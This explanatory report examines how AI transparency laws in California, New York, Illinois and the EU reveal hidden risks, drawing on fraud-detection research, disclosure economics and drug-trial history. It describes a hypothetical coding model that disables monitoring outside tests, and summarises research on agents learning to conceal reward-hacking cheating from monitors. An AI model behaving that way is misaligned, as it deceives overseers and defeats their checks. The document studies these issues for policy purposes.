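# Which parts of AI transparency law reveal hidden risks

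## What do AI transparency laws require?

AI transparency laws require companies that develop AI to tell the public, a government body or an outside evaluator about its risks. Current laws mainly cover general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and software agents, which people use in ways no developer planned. The European Union passed the first in 2024 as part of its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026. The American laws place few direct limits on what a company may build or sell. They are based on the idea that regulators, customers or researchers elsewhere can act on a danger if they learn of it early enough.

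That premise holds only if the laws reveal dangers that outsiders would not otherwise learn about. If a company already publishes its safety tests voluntarily, requiring it to do so reveals nothing new.

### Who knows what, and why dangers stay hidden

Nearly all the information about a new model's dangers starts out inside the company that made it. The developer trains the model and holds its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Its staff choose which tests to run and see the results first. They can see how customers use the model, and they often use it themselves to write code or run experiments before its public release. An outsider with an ordinary account can only send prompts and read replies through the developer's filters.

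*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of California's law, observes that the companies also hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, so a government that obtained the raw results might still struggle to judge them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed safety and security practices, pre-release testing and post-release effects among the areas where outsiders lacked information.

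A risk can stay hidden for different reasons. A *withheld risk* is one that the developer knows about but has not disclosed to the public or the regulator. Suppose a company's biologists find that a new model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, and the managers release it with a report that mentions only strong results in the life sciences. An *unexamined risk* is one that nobody knows about because nobody has tested for it. The same company might test carefully for help with pathogens and for attacks on office networks, but never test the model on the control software of water-treatment plants, which it could shut down. A *masked risk* is one that tests miss because the product behaves differently when tested. A coding model might leave its monitoring software alone in every trial, because the trials contain signs of testing, such as made-up company names, and then disable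 that software during real work.

An unexamined risk can become a withheld one, for example if an engineer runs the missing test on the water-plant software and the managers hide the result. The distinction still matters because a duty to disclose can cover only what somebody knows. Until someone ran the test, even an honest filing could not have mentioned the danger to the water plants.

### Five ways of getting the information out

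The *safety framework* is the most public mechanism in these laws. It is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as what level of hacking ability would count as dangerous, what safeguards would then apply and how the company would decide on release. Under the state laws, the developer posts the framework on its own website, so the regulator and the public read the same text. The company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Readers can learn what the company intends to look for and notice what is missing, but the framework may not include test results.

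Developers report results in a *risk assessment*, which gives their own judgement of how dangerous a particular model or use is and the evidence for it. Under the state laws, a large company must publish summaries of its assessments and their results when it releases a model. It also sends a state agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The public cannot obtain this summary through a public-records request.

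*Incident reports* cover events that have already happened. Developers send them to a government body, and in the three states members of the public may also file them. The statutes define a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly, and most of the categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Outsiders see only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, which is due to start in California in January 2027, in New York in January 2028 and in Illinois in January 2029.

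*Whistleblower channels* get information from employees, whether or not management has agreed to write it down. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report a grave danger or a breach of the law to public authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. Both states also keep these reports out of public records.

*Third-party access* is permission for people outside the company to test models or to inspect records and interview staff. The outsider produces the information, and who reads it varies. An evaluator hired by the developer may report only to the developer, whereas Illinois will require large developers to publish a redacted copy of an annual audit. Unlike the other mechanisms, access can let an outsider run a test that the developer never thought of, provided the outsider can use the model and not only check paperwork.

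### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Coverage depends first on computing power. The law's text, reproduced as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer of such models is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

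Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also write a framework, comply with it and summarise their risk assessments. The penalty clause, which lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million in civil penalties per violation, covers only large frontier developers. A start-up that spends heavily on computing but has little revenue must therefore report critical safety incidents to the state, but faces no civil penalty under that clause if it fails to do so.

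All three states define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
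- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm involving the model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

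These limits affect what the laws can uncover. If an AI medical adviser gave a hundred patients fatally wrong doses, one at a time, over a year, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition, because no single incident reaches the threshold and careless medical advice is not on the list. The word "foreseeable" could also cause problems, because a company that never tested for a danger may say that it could not have foreseen it. To prove otherwise, an outsider would need the evidence that the company did not collect.

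New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then replaced the text with one much closer to California's. The Governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some of the new wording is stricter than California's. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while a large developer in California must describe only how it "approaches" each one. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and it may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. Large developers must register with the office and pay its running costs. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation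 and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois went furthest of the three states. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) compared the state laws and found that Illinois had generally picked the stronger version where the two earlier laws differed. Illinois took whistleblower protections, which New York's RAISE Act lacks, from California, and the $3 million penalty for repeat violations from New York. It also added the first compulsory outside audit in any American AI law.

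The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028. For the first year, large developers must report incidents to Illinois but need not publish a framework under its law. This gap will matter little in practice because California's law already requires the same companies to post their frameworks publicly. DLA Piper's lawyers see this overlap as an emerging de facto national standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with these laws.

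When DLA Piper compared the state laws in July 2026, Congress had not passed an equivalent federal law. Two federal legislators, one from each party, had released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, large developers would hire independent verification organisations to audit them, and the federal government would license and oversee those organisations.

### The European Union

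The EU's AI Act covers far more than advanced models, but its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also decide to put a model in this class. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would ordinarily fall under the European rules but outside all three state laws. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

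Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision, covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, provided that the harm stems from the most capable models and can spread at scale. It sets no minimum number of deaths and no dollar threshold. The hundred patients with the wrong doses, who fall outside the American definition, might well count under this one.

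Differences in the duty to test matter more for unexamined risks. A company under Article 55 of the EU AI Act must evaluate its model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model against theft. The American states largely let developers choose their own tests. A developer sets its own thresholds, describes its own methods and must then do what it said it would, so it can comply by faithfully following a narrow framework. European regulators can at least ask whether the testing was good enough by an outside standard, although experts may disagree about what the state of the art is in such a young field.

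The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills in the detail. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the rest must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. Signatories accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule a risk out. They must also give the AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. European regulators therefore receive more before release than American regulators do, but confidentiality rules cover what they obtain under Article 55.

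The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks, according to another law firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. A developer that broke several Californian duties could owe more than $1 million, but it would take a great many violations to reach €600 million.

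| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | In force 1 January 2026 | In force 1 January 2027 | In force 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| **Models** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Presumption above 10^25 operations; Commission can add others |
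| **Companies with the fullest duties** | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Any provider of a model with systemic risk |
| **Risk in view** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California | Systemic risk, with no numerical minimum |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
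| **Safety framework** | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public from 2028 | Code signatories maintain one |
| **Risk assessment** | Summary public at release; internal-use summary to the Office of Emergency Services | Summary public at release; internal-use summary to the new state office | Summary public at release; internal-use summary to the state emergency agency | Legal duty; code signatories report to the AI Office before release |
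| **Incident reports** | To the Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | To the new state office, in confidence | To the emergency agency and Attorney General, in confidence | To the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Whistleblower channels** | Protection for certain staff | None in the act | Protection for certain staff | None among the Article 55 duties |
| **Third-party access** | Developer states how far it involved outsiders | Developer states how far it involved outsiders | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Commission can demand access to the model |

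By early December 2026, California had eleven months of experience with its law, and the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months. New York and Illinois had no experience with their laws.

### "Trust but verify"

The American laws share an origin as well as a vocabulary. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding California bill that would have required developers, among other things, to be able to shut their models down completely. *California's SB 53*, a history of the legislation by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, traces the later act to that veto. Newsom wanted rules based on firmer evidence, and in September 2024 he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a report. It appeared in June 2025 as the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

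Bommasani and Singer, its lead writers, and their colleagues offered eight principles in a spirit they called "trust but verify", without endorsing a particular bill. They reasoned roughly that the science of testing AI is immature, so legislators who write detailed safety rules now may well write the wrong ones. Since developers know most, the state should let them design their own precautions and require them to publish what they do. But developers also have reasons to describe their own work too favourably, so other people must be able to check it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting harm after release, and third-party evaluations under a safe harbour, which is a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who test in good faith. They drew partly on the history of consumer products and energy, which they read as showing that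 companies' expertise was most useful when others could independently verify the companies' claims.

Sources disagree about how much verification survived in SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the act as trusting companies to manage risk while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must wait for press reports, whistleblower tips or the Attorney General's own suspicions. The advocacy group was arguing against a national version of the law, so it had reason to stress weaknesses, but the statute supports this objection. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but no clause lets it test a model or demand the records behind a summary. A developer must publish the extent to which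 outside evaluators took part, but it may lawfully report that none did unless its own framework promised otherwise.

The checks California does have work mainly once someone is already suspicious. Companies must keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and a large developer can face a penalty for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. These provisions may deter a company from lying about a risk it is withholding, but they give nobody a reason to look for a risk that hasn't been examined. A company whose tests missed a masked risk could honestly report the reassuring results. Illinois's auditors will be able to see unredacted documents, but their task is to judge compliance with the law, and a developer can comply without knowing what its model can do. Of the bodies in the four regimes,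 only the European Commission has an express power to obtain a model and evaluate it itself, and a developer that refuses access risks the full fine.

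## How can one tell what brings hidden risks to light?

Illinois will require audits, the European Commission can test models itself, and California relies more on published documents and whistleblowers. To judge which approach reveals the most hidden risks, one would need to compare the risks each revealed with those it missed, and nobody has a list of the missed ones. For example, a state office that receives ten incident reports in a year cannot tell how many serious incidents went unreported.

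### Detection rate and detection share

Suppose that AI products contain 100 hidden hazards. Outside testers examine products that contain 10 of them and find 6. A whistleblower hotline covers all 100 and reveals 12 others, so 82 stay hidden. A mechanism's *detection rate* is the share of the hazards it covers that it reveals, which is 60% for the testers and 12% for the hotline. Its *detection share* is its share of all revealed hazards. The hotline has the larger detection share, with 12 of the 18 revealed hazards (67%) against the testers' 6 (33%).

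Someone who sees only the 18 known hazards can work out the shares but not the rates. A legislature that relied on the shares might fund the hotline. Yet if the testers did equally well everywhere, extending their work to every product would reveal about 60 hazards. They might well do worse on the other products, because they may have started with those that already looked suspicious. Trends are also ambiguous. If the hotline reveals 24 hazards the next year, products may have become more dangerous, or employees may have come to trust the hotline.

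Studies of past scandals start from cases that somebody exposed, so they mostly show what share of those cases each source revealed. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), for example, examines who revealed the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It could not include frauds that everybody missed, but the same three economists later found a way to estimate how many there were.

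### What the fall of Arthur Andersen exposed

Records of known fraud show what proportion of companies commit fraud and get caught. Dividing that proportion by the chance that a fraud gets caught gives the proportion that commit fraud at all. If 3% of companies commit fraud and get caught, and one fraud in three gets caught, then 9% commit fraud. The chance of getting caught is hard to estimate, though, because researchers can't see the frauds that escaped detection.

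*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) answers this question using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. One of its clients was Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in the autumn of 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to search the old accounts for anything Andersen had let through. Journalists, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) and the companies' own staff also examined the companies more closely. The companies had not expected this scrutiny, so they could not have planned their existing frauds around it.

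The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. One measure was restatements, which are companies' corrections of their past accounts, excluding simple clerical errors. The published figures imply restatements at 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the others (4.9%). If the two groups had misreported equally often, and if the closer scrutiny exposed everything at the former Andersen clients, then ordinary scrutiny caught 34% of cases (4.9 divided by 14.4).

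| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements other than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities-fraud class actions | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues put most trust in the first two measures in the table, which a new auditor was best placed to uncover. Pooling them gave a best estimate that 33% of fraud comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light through class actions. Dividing 3.4% by 33% suggests that about 10% were actually committing it, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The researchers use "fraud" loosely, because the companies settled these cases and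 no court ruled on whether anyone had intended to deceive.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If they had been, the method would overstate the fraud hidden at other companies. Andersen's conviction for obstructing justice may cast doubt on the assumption, although an appeal court unanimously overturned it. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, including statistical scores for suspicious-looking accounts, and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the main comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have worn off, and found no statistically significant difference, as one would expect if scrutiny had caused the earlier gap.

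The other assumption, that every fraud at the former Andersen clients came to light, is almost certainly false. If any stayed hidden, the normal chance of detection was even lower than one-third. The alarm after Enron probably also led people to examine other companies more closely than usual, which makes normal detection look better than it was. One-third is therefore best read as a rough upper limit. The estimate rests on fairly few cases, since the figures for auditor-detected fraud imply only 7 at former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere.

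This is the combined detection rate for auditors, regulators, journalists, employees and everyone else, in a field that already had compulsory disclosure and audits, as well as criminal penalties. The rate can't be applied directly to AI, because somebody always knows about a fraud, while even the developer may not know about some of the most important dangers of AI. There are also too few large frontier developers for such a comparison. But a regulator with access to models could use a similar method, picking some at random for much deeper testing and then checking how many of the hazards this testing found had already come to light by ordinary means.

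### Why silence should give bad news away

Economic theory in the early 1980s suggested that companies would reveal bad news even without a law requiring it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may stay silent but may not lie, and the buyer can count the apples after the sale.

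A seller with 100 apples will label the box, because the label raises the price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 gains by labelling too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until buyers treat an unlabelled box as empty. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer does best to adopt "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, and the salesman then does best to disclose everything.

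If AI worked like this, a ban on lying would be nearly enough, because a developer that published no results on biological weapons would in effect be admitting that its results were terrible.

The argument only works if buyers know that the seller has information. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggested that later work relax this assumption. Dye (1985) did so in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, where company managers only sometimes have private information. When managers disclose nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether they have any.

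In the apple example, if half the sellers have never counted their apples and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, buyers will value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples. Sellers who have counted more than 41 will label their boxes, and those who have counted fewer will keep quiet. Of every 100 sellers, 50 have not counted and hold 50 apples on average, while about 21 have counted fewer than 41 and hold about 21 on average. Their unlabelled boxes therefore average about 41 apples. A seller who knows that a box holds only 5 apples can sell it for the price of 41.

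If nine in ten sellers had counted, the cut-off would fall to about 24. A company gains less from silence when outsiders have good reason to think it has looked for problems. A rule that makes developers list the tests they ran therefore has some value, even without the results. In the earlier example of the model that could shut down water-treatment plants, a developer that said nothing about such plants might never have tested for the danger. If it had to disclose a test it had run, readers would know to ask what it found.

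Unravelling also depends on an audience that punishes silence. Grossman's buyers pay a silent seller less because they themselves will be short of apples. A firm buying a coding model may pay just as much for it even if the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Most of the people endangered by catastrophic risks are not the developer's customers, so market pressure to disclose is probably weaker than in these economic models, even when everyone knows that the developer has tested its model.

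### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The natural remedy for silence is to make disclosure compulsory. But a company has some choice about how much it knows.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, compared compulsory and voluntary disclosure when sellers and buyers can pay to learn more about what they are trading. People have more reason to investigate if they are allowed to keep the results to themselves. In Shavell's model, this led to too much investigation, and a duty to disclose was desirable for sellers, though buyers might need the right to stay silent. A later article, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, showed that this result depends on both sides being equally well informed at the start. When owners already know more about what they are selling, as AI developers do, compulsory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome.

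*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause, and consumers who buy less of a product they believe is harmful. When disclosure is voluntary, firms have two reasons to test. They can hide a bad result, and disclosing a good one frees them from the suspicion that falls on firms that disclose nothing. Mandatory disclosure removes both advantages, so fewer firms test. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule could be better for society.

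That conclusion supports voluntary disclosure less than it might seem to if the aim is to expose dangers. The social gain from the extra testing comes entirely from favorable results, because firms still withhold unfavorable ones. For AI, this means that developers would find some risks that would otherwise have gone unexamined, but would not disclose them. That could still help in practice, since a developer that privately finds a danger may fix it and employees who know about it may speak up, though the model includes neither possibility.

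Suppose a safety test is worth $3 million to a developer, after subtracting the cost of the test, because it helps to improve the product and reassure customers. There is a 10% chance of bad news, and disclosing it would cost $50 million in lost sales and delays. The expected cost of disclosure is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. That is more than the test is worth, so a developer that would have to disclose bad news has a financial incentive not to run the test.

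| Rule | Expected cost of disclosure | Net value of the test | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | $0 | +$3 million | Tests, and hides bad news |
| Duty to disclose | $5 million | −$2 million | Does not test |
| Duty to disclose, with a safe harbour that cuts the cost to $20 million | $2 million | +$1 million | Tests, and discloses |
| Duty to test and to disclose | $5 million | −$2 million | Tests because it must, and discloses |

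A safe harbour works here because it brings the cost of bad news below $30 million, the test's break-even point. Proposals to protect people who report AI incidents are based on the same idea. A duty to test works if violating it would cost the developer more than the $2 million saved by not testing.

The table assumes that developers obey the duty to disclose. Suppose instead that a developer could test, hide a bad result and risk only a $1 million fine, the maximum for a single violation in California. Even if it were certain to pay the fine after every bad result, hiding would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of testing. The developer would test and then keep quiet, even with the safe harbour, because disclosing a bad result would still cost $20 million. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation could make hiding considerably more expensive. But where the penalty for hiding is small, a disclosure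 law is more likely to lead developers to hide risks than to avoid testing for them.

Polinsky and Shavell noted that a duty to disclose would have no such drawback if the government could regulate testing perfectly. Real testing rules are cruder. They pointed out that American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. The EU tries to avoid such fixed tests by requiring state-of-the-art evaluation, and its success will depend on whether regulators can recognise a poor evaluation.

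They also found that, in their basic model, the choice of disclosure rule does not matter under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers who expect full compensation do not need to worry about the risk, and the firm still gains by learning what it will have to pay. Strict liability is little help with catastrophic risks, because a company cannot fully compensate people for harm that exceeds the value of everything it owns.

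This theory does not establish how much testing an AI disclosure law would deter, and developers have commercial reasons to test anyway. Still, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may resist publishing stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside assessors if nothing about the review becomes public. But outsiders then cannot judge the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix any problems the review found.

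### Penalties that select for concealment

Penalties can also lead an AI system to hide its misbehaviour. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models a developer that corrects an AI agent during training by withholding its reward whenever a monitor detects cheating, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. These penalties are part of the agent's training, not fines on companies, so the paper is relevant mainly to masked risks.

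The agent in the model can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task is impossible. Training makes the highest-scoring action more common. In an illustrative example, the agent gains 1 point for success and loses 0.3 for honest work on a solvable task, 0.05 for cheating and another 0.05 for concealing it. Without a penalty, open cheating scores 0.95, concealed cheating 0.90 and honest work at most 0.70, so the agent learns to cheat openly.

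Now the developer adds the penalty, with a monitor that detects 90% of open cheating but only 30% of concealed cheating. The average payoff from open cheating falls to 0.05, while the payoff from concealed cheating is still 0.60. If the agent is sure that it can solve a task, honest work has the highest payoff, at 0.70, and the penalty works. If the agent thinks its chance of solving the task is below about 86%, concealed cheating has a higher payoff than honest work. On impossible tasks, the monitor used to flag 90% of attempts and now flags 30%, so the developer sees a large improvement although the agent cheats as often as before. The monitor would have to detect more than 90% of concealed cheating on those tasks to make it not worthwhile.

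Hochberg found two changes that need not favour concealment. The developer can remove the reward for cheating altogether, for instance by repairing the flawed test that made cheating possible, or reward honest reports that a task is impossible. The second change was less reliable, since in simulations of a single neural network the agent often failed to learn honest reporting unless the reward for it came before the penalty.

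The paper also proposes a way to tell whether an agent has stopped cheating or learned to hide it. Like the Andersen study, it uses a second, more thorough check to estimate what the usual one misses. The developer keeps an independent monitor out of training. If the agent is hiding its cheating and this monitor detects 80% of it, the monitor will flag 80% of the attempts at impossible tasks in the example, compared with the training monitor's 30%. If the agent has stopped cheating, neither monitor will flag anything. The comparison fails if the agent can tell when the second monitor is checking it, or if the tricks that fool one monitor also fool the other.

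The evidence from real AI models is weaker than the theory. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which other researchers had penalised coding models using probes, classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Low probe scores predicted behaviour poorly. Of the 119 runs that passed a screen for low scores, 75 produced code whose pass rate was more than 10 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set of tests. A second check, which used the original model to score the same outputs, removed 52 of the 119 runs, but 33 of the remaining 67 still had such a gap.

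A gap like this does not prove deliberate cheating. Gaps of more than 30 points were also rarer under heavier penalties, appearing in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty and 13 of 90 with the heaviest. These runs are a good reason to check behaviour directly, but they are not evidence that penalties made concealment more common. Hochberg wants developers to tell an independent body which fix they applied and whether an independent monitor confirmed that it worked, because a count of incidents alone would not show which failures were fixed and which were hidden.

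### Four conditions for a hazard to come out

Together, the fraud evidence and the theory suggest that a hidden hazard comes to light only if someone learns of it, wants to report it, has a way to report it, and reaches someone able to act.

Unexamined and masked risks both fail the first condition. A duty to test can help reveal unexamined risks. Revealing masked risks requires either evidence from real use or tests that the system does not recognise or cannot evade.

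Whether a withheld risk comes to light depends on whether anyone who knows of it wants to tell. Dyck and colleagues found in their earlier study that access to information and monetary rewards both had a significant effect on whether someone became a whistleblower. Safe harbours also encourage people to tell, by making it less risky to speak.

Someone willing to disclose a risk still needs a safe way to do so. An engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and an outside researcher may fear that the developer will close their account or sue.

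Because a hazard must pass all four points, strengthening one may achieve little. If 70% of hazards got past each point, about 24% would come to light, and a perfect channel would raise that to only 34%. A report also does little good if the recipient lacks the authority, expertise or will to use it. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff, who was running a vast investment fraud, and failed to act on them.

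## What exposed undisclosed dangers in medicines?

Drug regulators receive far more information than AI regulators do. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may be sold. A company must register with the agency every trial it plans to rely on, fix its methods in advance and report the results those methods give. It must also hand over the raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyse independently. If telling a regulator about a danger were enough to make it public, it should have worked for medicines.

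### Antidepressants: two records of the same trials

A company can keep a failed trial out of the medical journals, where doctors read about drugs, even though it cannot remove the trial from the FDA's files. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records with the journals for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. For the eight older drugs, the researchers used FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews of the four newer drugs were on the agency's website. The reviews of all 12 drugs covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

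| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked successful, whereas the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) successful. In the 11 papers that conflicted with the FDA's conclusions, the main measure chosen in advance had shown no significant benefit, but the article highlighted a different, favourable result. Nine of the 11 omitted the main result altogether. On average, the drugs' effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

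The hidden fact here was a weak benefit rather than a direct harm, but patients accept side effects in exchange for a benefit, so exaggerating the benefit hides how poor the trade-off is. The companies and the FDA both knew the benefit was weak, and the law didn't require anyone else to be told. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The FDA had approved half of the 12 drugs by August 1996, more than 11 years before the comparison was published.

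One of the 12 was Paxil, made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). In June 2004 New York's Attorney General, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company over trials in children and adolescents. According to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*, the suit alleged that GSK had withheld evidence that Paxil worked no better than a placebo in young patients and in some cases was more likely to cause suicidal thoughts. It cited a 1998 memo about how to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data". But Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) pointed out that GSK had given the FDA the results of all its paediatric trials and had presented unfavourable ones at medical conventions. Most prescribing doctors were probably still unaware of the unfavourable results, although the regulator and some specialists knew about them.

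GSK settled that August for $2.5 million without admitting a violation. More importantly, the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* required GSK to post online summaries of every study of its drugs completed after 27 December 2000, and of older studies that mattered to doctors' judgement of drugs it was actively promoting. The state could ask for documents at random, including raw data, and for ten years GSK's chief legal officer had to certify compliance. Dyer (2004), in *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*, described the result as the industry's first comprehensive register.

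### Avandia: published results that nobody had added up

GSK started the register in September 2004 with 65 trials of a different product, the diabetes drug Avandia (rosiglitazone). In May 2007 two researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used the register to find a danger unrelated to the lawsuit.

*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) screened 116 trials and combined the results of the 42 suitable ones. Of those 42, 35 came from GSK's register, and 26 of those 35 had never appeared in a journal. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher for patients on Avandia than for those on a placebo or another treatment, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 98%. The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 64% higher, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

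Nissen and Wolski found the danger by comparing patients within each of the 42 trials and then combining those comparisons. Simply adding up the patients from all the trials would have missed it. In total, 86 of 15,560 patients on Avandia had heart attacks (0.55%), against 72 of 12,283 in the comparison groups (0.59%), which makes the drug look slightly safer. These totals mislead because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. ADOPT, one of the longest, followed people for about four years and had twice as many in its comparison groups as on Avandia, so pooling everyone adds many heart attacks from a long trial to the comparison total.

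In 1999 the FDA's own medical reviewer had already noted that Avandia raised weight and cholesterol, and recommended a study of long-term heart effects as a condition of approval. Waxman (2007), in *Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman*, told a congressional hearing that the FDA and GSK then agreed on ADOPT, a study meant to test control of blood sugar. Outside doctors and the World Health Organization later raised the question of heart risks, but the FDA never required a thorough study of them, he said. European regulators did require one, called RECORD, but its partial results in 2007 were inconclusive.

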